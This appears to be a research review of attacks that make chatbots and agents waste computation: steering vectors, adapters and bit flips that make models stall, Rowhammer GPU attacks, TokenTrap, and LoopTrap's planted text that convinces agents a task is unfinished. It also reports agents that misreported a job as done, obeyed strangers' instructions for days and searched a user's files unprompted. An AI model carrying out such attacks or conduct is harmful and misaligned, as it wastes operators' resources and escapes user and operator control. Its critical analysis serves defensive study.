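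The study by Zhou and colleagues gives the most direct comparison, because 451 people and 31 simulators attempted the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same agent. Short messages made up 29% of the people's turns but 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. People accused the agent of being ridiculous, while simulators tended to try another approach. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

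Simulated users also write more than real ones. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, collected 1,000 real chatbot conversations and had seven simulators pursue the same goals. Real users averaged 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators based on general-purpose models averaged between 309 and 2,102. If the simulated user in the attack study is similarly wordy, the study's token counts are too high for the number of turns. Liu and colleagues also found that simulated users were more easily satisfied than real ones, but that shouldn't shorten conversations in the attack study, because the judge decides when to stop.

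Training a model to imitate users doesn't reliably make it behave like real ones. The model trained this way in *Flipping the Dialogue* wrote 90 words per conversation in Liu and colleagues' comparison, fewer than real users. It scored 62 out of 100 on Zhou and colleagues' index of how closely models resemble people, below most of the general-purpose models. Different groups of people scored about 93 when compared with each other. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks.

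Results can also depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the user model in a set of online-shopping tasks, and the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also found that simulated users predicted the agent's success less well for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. The attack study used only one user model, so nobody knows how much its turn counts would change with another.

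The model used as the judge and the simulated user also generated the example dialogues from which the researchers derived their alterations, with the same instructions for the cooperative user. The altered models were therefore tested with the same simulated user they had been prepared for. The arithmetic problems and the demanding user offer a partial check, since neither appeared in those dialogues, but using a different model as the user would be a better one. The results for the hidden instruction and the forced opening don't have this weakness, because neither method involved training.

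### Simulated users who can leave

Researchers who study conversational search have been building simulated users with limited patience for years. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), a survey, describes a 2021 simulator with separate settings for cooperativeness and patience, where patience is the maximum number of turns the user will spend. In *Exploiting Simulated User Feedback for Conversational Search* (2023), patience falls with each turn in which the user has to give feedback, and the conversation ends when it reaches zero. The simulator in *Simulating and Modeling the Risk of Conversational Search* (2022) records a failure when the system asks more questions than the user will tolerate, and the simulated user also gives up after a set number of bad questions.

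M R and colleagues make patience random in their work on questions about images. Their impatient user answers p questions and then asks for the result, where

Pr(p ≤ b) = (b / B)^1.5

Here B is the maximum number of questions and b is any whole number from 1 to B. When B is 10, this user has a 35% chance of stopping after five questions or fewer and answers about 6.5 questions on average. Adding such a user to the attack test would be simple and would show how many conversations end because the user leaves before getting an answer.

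The exponent of 1.5 is a guess, and it apparently leads the formula to predict too many answers. With the limit of 15 questions that M R and colleagues set for their human participants, the formula predicts about 9.5 answers per conversation, but they averaged fewer than five.

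## Changing a model so that it keeps asking

Coalson and colleagues tried altering a model's activations, training an adapter and flipping bits. With each method, they looked for the change that made the model most likely to write replies that delayed the answer.

### How steering works

A language model represents each token in the conversation as a list of numbers called an activation. In Llama3-8B, each activation contains 4,096 numbers. Each layer of the network adjusts the activations, and after the last layer the model uses the newest token's activation to choose the next token. Steering means adding another list of numbers, the steering vector, to an activation partway through the network. The vector isn't text, so users and people reading the conversation logs can't see it.

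Researchers usually find a steering vector by subtraction. They run the model on prompts that produce a certain behaviour and on prompts that don't, average the activations in each group, and take the difference. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does this for refusals:

r = (average activation on refused prompts) − (average activation on answered prompts)

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for refused prompts and (1, 1) for answered ones. Then r is (2, 0). Adding a positive multiple of r to an activation moves it towards the refused group. Setting the activation's first number to zero removes the part that points along r.

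*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that both operations work on real models. Chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but far fewer after the researchers removed the direction from their activations. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions.

Subtraction needs many examples of the behaviour. Harmful requests reliably produce refusals, but no kind of request reliably made the four models in the attack study stall. A researcher could provoke stalling with a hidden instruction to ask questions, but then the difference between the averages would partly reflect the instruction. Coalson and colleagues do not report trying this.

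Instead, they had Qwen2.5-32B write several thousand conversations in which an assistant never quite answers the request. They then searched for vectors that would make each of the four models likely to write the same replies. Each layer has its own vector, and the software adds it at a single point, the last token of the user's message:

h_ℓ → h_ℓ + v_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the activation at that token in layer ℓ, and v_ℓ is the vector for that layer. The model draws on the activations of earlier tokens as it writes its reply, so a change at one token can affect the whole reply. The software adds the vectors again after each new message from the user.

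The search looks for the vectors that minimise

L(v) = −Σ_i log p(a_i | x, a_1, …, a_{i−1}; v)

where x is the conversation up to and including the user's message, a_i is the i-th token of the recorded reply, and p is the probability that the model gives this token with the vectors in place. A token with a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the total, while one with a probability of 50% adds only 0.7. The search changes the vectors and leaves the model's weights alone.

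Any change that makes the recorded replies more likely will lower the total, including copying their tone, because the formula has no term specific to questions or delay. The recorded assistant was designed to be friendly, and in the conversation about environmental issues, seven of the nine steered replies opened by thanking the user.

### How long steered conversations last

The table shows the average number of turns under steering in the test that ends after ten turns. All four models averaged 1.0 to 1.1 turns when unaltered.

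| Model | Everyday requests, cooperative user | Everyday requests, demanding user | Arithmetic, cooperative user | Arithmetic, demanding user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.6 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 8.5 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Falcon3-10B | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-22B | 8.1 | 9.0 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

Steering multiplied the number of turns by 8.6 on average and by 9.9 in the largest case, close to the maximum the test allows.

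Steering's average was much higher than those of the hidden instruction and the forced opening, which multiplied turns by 5.0 to 5.8, but most of its lead comes from arithmetic problems. On everyday requests, steering was clearly ahead in only three of the eight comparisons. The hidden instruction did better on Mistral-22B with both kinds of user, the forced opening did better on Falcon3-10B, and steering tied with the instruction on Llama3-8B with the cooperative user. Coalson and colleagues count steering as the strongest method in 42 of 48 comparisons, but that count also covers input and output tokens and treats ties as wins.

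An integrator that already controls the serving software could therefore often get the same result with a sentence of text. Steering has the advantage of working on every model. Its worst average was 7.0 turns, while the instruction and the forced opening both averaged fewer than two turns on arithmetic with Qwen2.5-3B.

Steering also works when the user insists on an answer. On everyday requests, all four models took about one turn longer with the demanding user than with the cooperative one. It isn't clear why, but the demanding user ends every message in much the same way, so the vector may work more consistently because it is always applied to a similar activation.

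Coalson and colleagues switched the steering off after nine replies so that the model could answer in the tenth. Otherwise, most arithmetic conversations would have had no final answer to mark. The altered Falcon3-10B kept asking about the environment even with the steering off, but other conversations ended differently. When a demanding user wanted to know why the death penalty should be abolished, Qwen2.5-3B asked questions for nine turns and began a full answer as soon as the steering stopped.

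The accuracy scores therefore mostly measure how an ordinary model answers after nine rounds of questions. With the demanding user, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 85.9% to 65.7% and Llama3-8B from 83.1% to 75.6%, while Falcon3-10B rose from 82.4% to 90.5%. Coalson and colleagues conclude that their method largely preserves correctness. But a real attacker would have no reason to stop after nine turns, and these scores don't measure a model's accuracy while someone is steering it.

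Conversations with Qwen2.5-3B grew steadily longer as the number of steered turns rose from one to six, which is good evidence that the vectors themselves cause the delay. The gains levelled off from seven turns on, probably because a fair number of conversations had already ended by then. The recorded assistant was allowed to give small pieces of information, and the judge counts everything provided so far, so the pieces can eventually add up to a complete answer.

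### Do models have a direction for stalling?

The title of the attack study refers to "universal activations", meaning that one set of vectors works on a given model whatever the user asks. The researchers had to find a new set for each of the four models.

In that sense, the claim is well supported. The vectors came from conversations about everyday requests with a cooperative user, but they worked at least as well on arithmetic and with a demanding user. Ten example replies were too few to find useful vectors, but between a hundred and a thousand gave most of the full effect. So few examples would not have been enough if every topic needed its own vector.

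A stronger claim would be that models already have an internal direction that represents putting off an answer, and that steering only pushes the model along it. The researchers ran two experiments relevant to this claim.

In one experiment, they steered Qwen2.5-3B at a single layer instead of at all of them. Steering the earliest layer produced 86 to 95% of the full effect, depending on whether they measured turns, input tokens or output tokens. Layers 5 to 20 produced 59 to 90%, and the last layer at most 30%.

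Coalson and colleagues think an early change more likely works well because more of the network comes after it, so the result doesn't show that the earliest layer contains a concept of stalling. A vector added that early is also a bit like an invisible extra word at the end of the user's message. A hidden instruction makes models ask questions too, but that doesn't show that its words are a direction inside the model.

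The other experiment looked for the learned directions in an unsteered model. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the directions learned for Llama3-8B and the model's own activations, both in ordinary single-turn conversations and in stalling conversations that steering had produced earlier. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At layer 10, where the difference was clearest, the similarity was 8 to 51% higher in the stalling conversations. It was also far higher than for ten random directions.

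The comparison with random directions is a weak test. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost any other direction, with a typical similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A trained vector would probably have a higher similarity than that, whatever its purpose.

The rise of 8 to 51% is better evidence, but stalling conversations differ from ordinary ones in that they have more turns and contain questions, thanks and promises of an answer. The learned vectors could resemble the model's activations for any of these features. A stricter test would compare the learned vectors with vectors trained in the same way for a different behaviour, such as thanking the user and then answering.

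The increase was also confined to the middle layers, roughly 7 to 13, with little sign of it in the early layers. If Llama3-8B is like Qwen2.5-3B, steering works best at layers where the model doesn't naturally use these directions. That would fit the idea that an early vector acts as a cue for later layers to process. However, the two experiments used different models, so this is only a guess.

Coalson and colleagues claim only that the models have some internal structure that correlates with stalling. They note that some of their vectors may accompany stalling without causing it, for example by keeping the replies fluent, and that the relevant computation may happen in other layers or in ways that a similarity score can't capture.

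Caution is also needed because the direction the search finds seems to depend on the examples it starts from. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the example conversations, the resulting vectors had only 34 to 53% of the usual effect on Qwen2.5-3B. Examples from a 1.5-billion-parameter model produced more turns than the original examples but far fewer tokens.

The evidence for refusal is stronger because researchers found that adding the direction causes refusals and removing it stops them. The attack study has no removal test. If removing the learned directions stopped an ordinary model from asking even necessary questions, that would be good evidence that the model relies on those directions.

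A single direction does not fully explain even refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resemble each other more than they resemble refusals of underspecified requests, which are probably the kind most similar to clarifying questions. Even so, steering along the different directions had much the same effect on how often models refused. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work from 2025 in which one group of researchers found families of directions that control refusal, and another separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing.

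If several directions can produce the same behaviour, the success of one steering vector shows that a model is easy to push into that behaviour. It shows little about how the model normally produces it, but an attacker doesn't need to know that.

### Adapters make the change permanent

An attacker has to steer a model afresh at every turn, whereas an adapter builds the same behaviour into the weights.

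The researchers used a common kind of adapter called LoRA. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices, and LoRA adds a correction to each of them:

W → W + BA

W is the original matrix with d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, limits how complicated the correction can be. When r is 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so correcting a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix takes only 8,192 numbers, while the matrix itself contains almost 17 million.

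The training, like the search for steering vectors, is meant to make the recorded stalling replies more likely. Coalson and colleagues trained adapters of rank 1 and rank 16 for two of their models and tested them with the cooperative user. The table compares the average number of turns for the adapters, steering, and the bit flips discussed below.

| Change | Qwen2.5-3B, everyday requests | Llama3-8B, everyday requests | Qwen2.5-3B, arithmetic | Llama3-8B, arithmetic |
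|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Steering | 7.6 | 8.5 | 9.7 | 9.6 |
| Adapter, rank 1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| Adapter, rank 16 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 9.2 | 8.6 |
| 25 bit flips | about 5 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The adapters multiplied the number of turns by 6.6 to 9.2. They were about as effective as steering on everyday requests and slightly less effective on arithmetic. The trained parameters made up 0.03% to about 1% of the model's total.

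Raising the rank from 1 to 16 made little difference, which Coalson and colleagues take as a sign that stalling is a simple change to the weights. They may be right, but "rank 1" makes the change sound smaller than it is. The researchers corrected every matrix in the model's main layers, so even the rank-1 adapter for Llama3-8B contains about 2.6 million trained numbers, which is small compared with the model's eight billion but far more than a single direction contains.

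An adapter doesn't switch off after nine replies, so these results better reflect what a victim would experience. At most four of the 250 arithmetic conversations produced a number in the required format, too few to calculate accuracy.

Some of the other 246 users may still have got an answer. With the rank-1 adapter, Llama3-8B averaged 8.3 turns on arithmetic, and a conversation ends before the tenth turn only if the judge accepts the answer. An average that low requires at least 45 early endings, even if they all came after the first reply. The judge therefore accepted dozens of conversations that contained no number in the required format. Perhaps the model sometimes gave the answer in ordinary prose, or the simulated user worked it out. The adapter clearly ruins the model for arithmetic, but the published figures don't show how many users eventually learned the answer.

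### Changing 25 bits

Flipping bits is the smallest of the three changes. The models in the study store each weight as 16 bits: one for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and ten for the remaining digits. Flipping the last bit barely changes the weight, but flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies it by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used one such flip to reduce the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80% to less than 0.5%. Turn amplification requires more precision, because the model has to remain fluent and polite while it fails to answer. Coalson and colleagues searched for the 25 flips, each in a different weight, that most increased the likelihood of the recorded stalling replies.

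On everyday requests, these flips multiplied the number of turns by 3.4 on average across the two models, and by 4.6 for Qwen2.5-3B. On arithmetic, conversations got only about half a turn longer. The researchers think this is because the search used only everyday requests. To save memory, the search also used conversations of at most three turns, which may have weakened the effect in long conversations.

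Accuracy on arithmetic fell from 86.4% to 81.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 82.0% to 72.6% for Llama3-8B. Coalson and colleagues describe accuracy as largely intact, which understates Llama3-8B's 9.4-point loss. An operator that routinely tests its running models on arithmetic could notice a drop of this size.

Making a single reply endless takes fewer bit flips than turn amplification. *BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) needed between one and four on each of ten models. This makes sense because it only had to suppress the token that ends a reply, while turn amplification depends on the content of the whole reply.

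### Can an attacker flip the right bits?

Coalson and colleagues relied on earlier work for a way to flip the bits. That method, Rowhammer, disturbs bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. To use it, an attacker would need a copy of the model, to work out which bits to flip, and permission to run programs on the graphics card that holds the victim's copy.

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. In 2025, Lin and colleagues tested four sections of memory on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, and found eight bits they could flip. Each bit has a fixed place in memory and flips in only one direction, so an attacker has to get the right part of the victim's model into that place.

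GPUHammer showed that an attacker can break a model by trial and error, without much precision. The researchers shifted the victim's model by a random distance up to 50 times, flipped one bit each time, and reported the worst damage. They tested four of their eight usable bits this way, and two made almost no difference because they landed in the less important digits of a weight. Changing 25 chosen bits is much harder, and eight usable bits are too few. To support the claim that 25 flips are feasible, Coalson and colleagues cite their own earlier study on bypassing models' safety training.

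Usable bits are no longer scarce, at least on some cards. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found about 14,000 per memory section on the A6000, roughly 7,000 times as many as were found in 2025. On four workstation cards of the same generation, it found between 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte.

Other attacks from 2026 make the 25-bit limit look less important. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes how to corrupt the tables that control which memory each program on the card can use. The attacker can then read and write anything in the card's memory and go on to take control of the whole computer. Two other attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, work similarly. A takeover of this kind took about a minute on each of the four cards with GPUThor's method, but almost 22 hours on the A6000 with the 2025 method.

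An attacker with that much access no longer needs to find 25 weak bits in the right places. They could overwrite as many weights as they liked, and so make every change that an adapter would make. They could also steal the operator's data or shut the service down, so they would need an unusual motive to make the chatbot ask too many questions instead.

Error-correcting memory gives operators some protection by repairing any single flipped bit in a group of 16 bytes. The A6000 supports it but leaves it off by default. According to the 2025 study, it slows machine-learning work by 3 to 10% and takes up about 6.5% of the memory. Not every card offers it, according to Tom's Hardware.

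Error correction used to stop all known attacks on graphics memory, but GPUThor can flip two or three bits in the same group. Error correction can't repair two flips, so the card crashes. Lin and colleagues crashed the A6000 about once an hour this way, which is an effective but ordinary denial-of-service attack. Three flips can go undetected, but they found only one such case in the four memory sections they tested. Making 25 chosen changes with undetected flips, without crashing the card, seems unrealistic. Taking over the computer is still possible, though the researchers needed about four days of preparation and assumed that nobody else was using the card.

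A second protection, IOMMU, restricts which parts of the computer's main memory a graphics card can reach. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* reports that it is off by default and that one of the 2026 attacks works even when it is on. IOMMU protects main memory rather than the card's own memory, where the weights of a running model are normally stored.

Isolating customers from one another helps more. Lin and colleagues explained in 2025 that NVIDIA's system for partitioning a card keeps each customer's data in a separate section of memory, which prevents one customer from tampering with another's model in this way. Giving each customer a whole card does the same.

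The type of card matters too. Tom's Hardware reports that the GDDRHammer and GeForge attacks worked on most of the 25 cards tested with GDDR6 memory, but failed on cards with the newer GDDR6X or GDDR7. GPUThor produced no flips on NVIDIA's newer L4 and L40 cards or on the A30, which uses HBM, a different type of memory. GPUHammer had already failed on the A100, another HBM card. NVIDIA's large data-centre cards, including the H100, also use HBM, so the big chatbot services are probably not exposed to the attacks known so far. Lin and colleagues warn that a more sophisticated method might still work on the cards that resisted theirs.

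For now, the operators most at risk are small ones that run a downloadable model on a rented workstation card, share that card with strangers and have error correction turned off. Such arrangements exist. Three of the four cards in the GPUThor study were rented from a cloud provider that did not let customers turn on error correction.

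## Prolonging a conversation through messages alone

Most people who talk to a chatbot can't alter its weights, software or memory, but they can send it messages. A user who wanted to waste an operator's money could start with a vague request, answer the chatbot's questions without giving the missing fact, or reject every answer as not quite right.

If the user withholds an essential fact, the chatbot can keep asking for it without making any mistake, and the operator pays for every turn. This falls outside Coalson and colleagues' definition of turn amplification because the chatbot never gets what it needs to answer.

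The attacker has to produce a message for each of those turns. A second language model can play the user, but it has to read the same growing conversation as the chatbot, so if the two models are similar in size, the attacker uses about as much computation as the victim. A script that sends the same short message every time uses almost none, but it works only if the chatbot keeps giving full replies.

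No published study seems to have tried either method on a chatbot in public use. The simulated users in *Asking Forever* all wanted an answer, and the unaltered models nearly always gave them one in the first reply. An attacker who relied on vague requests would first have to find ones that a model won't answer with a guess.

Some models probably make easier targets than others. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) simulates complaints in which the customer and the service agent have different information. GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B tended to take more turns than DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-32B, and the extra turns didn't necessarily bring the complaint closer to a resolution. But the simulated customers had a problem to resolve, so the results are only weak evidence of what a hostile customer could do.

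### A trap for scammers' chatbots

The best evidence on repeated messages comes from a proposal to use them against scammers. *Your Token Is Gone* (Xing, Wang and Yu, 2026) describes TokenTrap, a system that responds to a suspected scammer's chatbot with harmless tasks that can never be completed. The scammer pays for the computation, and TokenTrap reveals no passwords or payment details.

The test task involves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. A model can calculate as many examples as it likes, but no number of examples amounts to a proof. The researchers built three targets to work on it:

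- A single agent writes a solution, looks for fatal flaws in it and starts again.
- Two workers produce material, a supervisor combines it, and an auditor rejects the result because it isn't a proof. One message from outside sets off four calls to the model.
- A committee of three agents has to agree, but one accepts only a formal derivation, another wants working code, and the third always finds an objection.

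The table shows the total tokens each target used. The last two columns come from a later experiment, in which the researchers reran TokenTrap and then changed the tasks so that the target could accept its work as finished.

| Target | TokenTrap, 50 rounds | Generic request to continue, 50 rounds | TokenTrap again, 50 rounds | Target can accept its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1,333,546 | 1,310,624 | 1,442,675 | 2,079 |
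| Workers, supervisor and auditor | 866,520 | 1,297,106 | 921,548 | 8,217 |
| Committee | 304,447 | 1,317,531 | 299,931 | 3,233 |

One ordinary reply without such a task took 536 tokens. TokenTrap multiplied that number by 2,487 for the single agent, 1,616 for the team with an auditor and 568 for the committee.

These multiples depend heavily on when the researchers chose to stop. After five rounds, the single agent had used 6,976 tokens, 13 times as many as one ordinary reply. By round 15, the conversation had filled the model's 32,768-token context window, the most text it can process at once. From then on, every round added as many tokens as 61 ordinary replies. Another 50 rounds would have more than doubled the reported multiple without making the method any better.

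The mathematics also contributed little to the token totals. For comparison, the researchers sent a generic request to continue 50 times, with the whole conversation in the input each time. This used 98% as many tokens as TokenTrap with the single agent, about 50% more than with the auditor, and more than four times as many as with the committee. TokenTrap's teams passed on only what the next round needed, such as the latest objection, so they had less text to process.

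TokenTrap kept the single agent busy for 98 minutes, compared with 17 for the generic request, a difference that the token totals don't show. Models write much more slowly than they read, so the endless task probably made the model write more. Even so, the generic request is more worrying for an operator, because it suggests that a hostile user could get most of the effect by repeatedly sending a short message.

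### Why the conversations ended

When the target could accept its work, token use fell by about 99% or more, and the conversations ended within two rounds. The single agent improved its answer until it accepted the result, then wrote a fixed closing phrase that made the software stop. The auditor could approve partial progress, and the committee could agree.

Xing and colleagues attribute the cost to the refusal to accept the work rather than to the number of rounds. But in a preliminary run, conversations using the milder tasks without a closing phrase also lasted at least 50 rounds, so harsh criticism was unnecessary. A simpler explanation is that the software kept prompting the model for another reply, and nothing the model wrote could make it stop.

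An ordinary chatbot replies to every message and leaves the user to decide when to end the conversation. A closing phrase can help if the model produces it only once it has answered the request. A model that someone has altered to keep asking questions would be unlikely to produce one, so the operator would need a check outside the model to determine whether the request has been answered.

Watching for signs of completion doesn't always work, even with an unaltered model. In another version of the experiment, the researchers kept the endless tasks but stopped a conversation as soon as the target's output suggested it had finished or was avoiding the task. This rule ended two of the committee's three runs early, one of them after only two rounds. It ended one run in three with the auditor and made almost no difference with the single agent.

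All of these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, running on a single graphics card, and no scammer was involved. The researchers wrote the roles of the target agents themselves, including the auditor that always rejects the work. Someone sending messages to a real scam chatbot couldn't add such an auditor and would have to hope that the scammer's software contained something similar. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the scammer could also limit the number of turns or abandon conversations that bring in no money, and they don't claim to have shown that TokenTrap reduces fraud.

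Each of the original TokenTrap totals comes from a single run. The paper also describes the experiment on accepting work as five runs of up to 20 rounds in one place and as three runs of up to 50 in another. The main result probably holds either way, because the drop from 1.44 million tokens to about 2,000 is so large, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### Text that makes a finished task look unfinished

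An agent can take many steps before it replies to the user. It might search the web, read a few pages and run a calculation, and after each step it decides whether the task is complete. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on that decision. The attacker puts text in a web page, document or plugin that the agent will read, and the text leads the agent to conclude that the task is unfinished.

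This attacker needs no access to the model and doesn't have to message the agent. The user who requested the task isn't involved in the attack. What the agent reads also tends to stay in its input for later steps, so the operator pays to process it repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues make this point about malicious tool results.

Xu and colleagues began with ten kinds of text. Some misstate how much of the task is complete, and others appeal to an authority, add impossible requirements, or reward the agent for continuing. The researchers tested them on 60 tasks from GAIA, a collection of questions that require several steps and tools. The study's "eight agents" are eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in the same agent software. The tools were simulated, so the agents received plausible search results without visiting real websites.

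With these fixed texts, the agents took 2.33 times as many steps on average. In the paper's table of results, GPT-4o-mini was the most affected, at 3.50 times, and GLM-5 the least, at 1.31. But in the paper's discussion of the averages, GPT-4o is the most affected and Gemini-3-Pro the least, so the ranking isn't very reliable. Kimi-K2-Thinking took slightly fewer steps with three of the ten kinds of text.

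LoopTrap is a program that adapts the planted text to the agent it targets. It first gives the agent four trivial questions, each with and without planted text, to find which kinds of text affect the agent most. It then has GPT-4o write several candidates for the task, picks the most promising one, and examines the agent's behaviour if the attack fails. It saves successful patterns for later. In the table, which compares LoopTrap with simpler methods, an attack counts as successful if it more than doubled the number of steps.

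| Method | Successful attacks | Average increase in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed texts chosen at random | 56.6% | 2.14 times |
| GPT-4o asked to write a text, with no further method | 62.3% | 2.55 times |
| The best fixed text for each model | 71.7% | 2.61 times |
| LoopTrap | 86.3% | 3.57 times |

The largest increase was 25 times. Adapting the text mattered particularly for Gemini-3-Pro, which took an average of 1.74 times as many steps with the fixed texts but 4.31 times as many with LoopTrap. A model's resistance to familiar attacks is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to one designed for it.

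LoopTrap's final success rate of 86.3% is the share of cases in which it found at least one text that worked, given 20 rounds for each model and task and up to three attempts per round. The rate was 79% after five rounds. During these attempts, LoopTrap could also read what the agent had done, including its reasoning. An attacker who plants text on a website can't normally see this, so they would need a similar agent to practise on.

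The paper calls these loops "unbounded", which is also too strong for the average result. An agent that takes 3.57 times as many steps costs its operator more, but it doesn't run forever. Xu and colleagues measured how long the agents worked, but not whether their answers were still correct.

The most useful finding for chatbot operators is that tasks with an objective test of completion were less vulnerable to the attack. For example, text that invoked an authority multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology questions but by only 1.68 in mathematics, where an agent can check its result. A similar pattern should apply to clarifying questions. A program can check whether a user who wanted three examples has received three, but a holiday plan could always take one more preference into account.

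### Loops that nobody planned

Agents can get stuck in loops without an attacker. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the source code of 6,549 public agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or tool without an effective limit. Their program traces how one part of an agent can trigger another, finds paths that lead back to their starting point, and checks whether a turn limit, timeout or budget covers the whole path.

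This produced 340 candidates, which GPT-5.5 narrowed down to 74. Two of the researchers then reviewed the code and confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects, about 0.7% of the total. The most common faults were software retrying a failed step indefinitely (17 cases), a model that could keep requesting tools (16), and several agents that could converse with no limit on turns (14).

NVIDIA's published code for a virtual assistant, for instance, prompts the model again whenever its reply is empty. It adds another message to the conversation each time and sets no limit on retries. Normally the model will produce a proper reply after a try or two. If it doesn't, each attempt takes more computation than the one before because the conversation is longer.

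Most of the popular frameworks for building agents already provide limits, but developers can leave them out or put them in the wrong place. A cap on how many turns an agent may take doesn't help if another part of the program keeps restarting it. In 26 of the 68 cases, the model's output controlled whether the loop ended.

The count is probably too low, since Hou and colleagues found seven more faults when they checked the warnings of other tools. But they confirmed the faults by inspecting code, which shows that a loop could run indefinitely, not how often one does. They also excluded cases where an agent's lack of progress can be detected only from the meaning of its messages, so their test would miss a chatbot that keeps asking a person needless questions.

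In *AI makes mistakes, too*, technology journalist Reed Albergotti (2026) describes such a loop on his own account. He asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to revive an ambitious project and then went travelling. The agent kept reviewing the same data. He had never set a limit on automatic credit purchases, and his account bought more credit in $5 steps, on some days more than 20 times. He ended up paying almost $500.

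Albergotti then asked Codex to help him get a refund and ended up relaying messages between it and OpenAI's customer-support chatbot. He didn't get his money back. He was the only person in the exchange, which could continue only while he was willing to relay the messages.

### Two agents that keep each other talking

If software passes on the messages instead, neither side gets bored. Suppose a customer's assistant asks a shop's chatbot about a late parcel. The chatbot asks for the order number, which the assistant doesn't have, so the assistant asks where to find it. The chatbot says that depends on how the customer placed the order, and asks how they did. Each question is a sensible attempt to help, but only the customer knows the answer, and nobody has told either agent when to go back and ask them.

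Each agent's software treats an incoming message as something to answer, so a polite goodbye can set off another reply. The agents could stop if one of them were able to stay silent, or if the software detected that the exchange was over, but neither happens automatically. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) had pairs of agents act out counselling sessions and found that the agents often failed to recognise a natural stopping point, even with access to the complete conversation.

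The agents may also lose track of their roles. In the counselling simulations, the agent playing the patient occasionally started behaving like the counsellor. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of drift in more than 2,500 conversations between agents, mostly about transactions. Depending on the model and the subject, up to 70% of conversations contained an agent that abandoned its role and mirrored its partner. The problem appeared from about seven agent turns onwards. Requiring structured replies reduced the rate to 9%.

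Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute the drift partly to having no person to keep the conversation on course. They didn't study endless questioning, but role drift could plausibly cause it. If a customer's assistant begins to imitate the support chatbot, both may keep asking for details without providing any.

The clearest documented case of agents questioning each other for days was deliberate. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested live agents that could use email, run programs and talk on the chat service Discord. The researchers got the idea from an incident in which two agents seemed unable to stop replying to each other. The agents' owner panicked and shut one of them down, but it later turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep the exchange going.

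The researchers then tried to create a real loop. A person who didn't own the agents made four attempts, using ordinary messages:

1. The person asked an agent to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. It stopped after about three minutes.
2. The person asked it to monitor a file that each check would alter. The agent started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the job was done.
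3. The person asked it to compare notes with a second agent. The second agent mistook its own messages for those of a twin, but sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.
4. The person told both agents to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They were still talking at least nine days later.

The last attempt comes closest to directly testing whether messages alone can prolong a conversation. Coalson and colleagues used a hidden instruction to make models ask questions, but only someone in the operator's position could have given it. In the last attempt, an outsider had the same kind of influence because the agents took instructions from strangers and kept following them after the strangers left. A single instruction replaced all the messages a hostile user would otherwise have to send.

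However, the agents used only about 60,000 tokens in nine days. In the malicious-tool attack that Zhou and colleagues studied, one model averaged more than that on a single request. Besides exchanging questions, the agents also designed a system for coordinating their work, though nobody had asked for one. The paper concludes that all four attempts consumed a disproportionate amount of computation, but this is hard to reconcile with the first, in which the agent behaved sensibly.

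According to NDTV's *I Love You* (2026), a man who had been ill went to bed one night in October 2026 without telling the two agents on his laptop. One agent asked the other whether it had heard from him. Over the next six hours, the agents searched his files for contact details, looked for ways to reach the emergency services and sent him dozens of messages. The story rests on one person's posts and screenshots on X, so it is weak evidence. If it is accurate, the agents had no rule for what to do when nobody replied, and they kept seeking an answer that only he could give.

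There seems to be no documented case from 2025 or 2026 of two deployed customer-service agents trapping each other in a loop of clarifying questions. But something like this could happen in software that developers have published, where Hou and colleagues found 14 unlimited conversations.

### Where clarifying questions differ

In LoopTrap and most of the loops in source code, the extra work happens between a user's message and the agent's reply. An agent could take 25 times as many steps and still finish the task in one turn. The user might notice a delay but doesn't have to do anything to keep the loop going. Clarifying questions, however, need an answer each time, so they are limited by the patience of the person answering. The figures for LoopTrap therefore can't be used to estimate how many questions a chatbot would ask.

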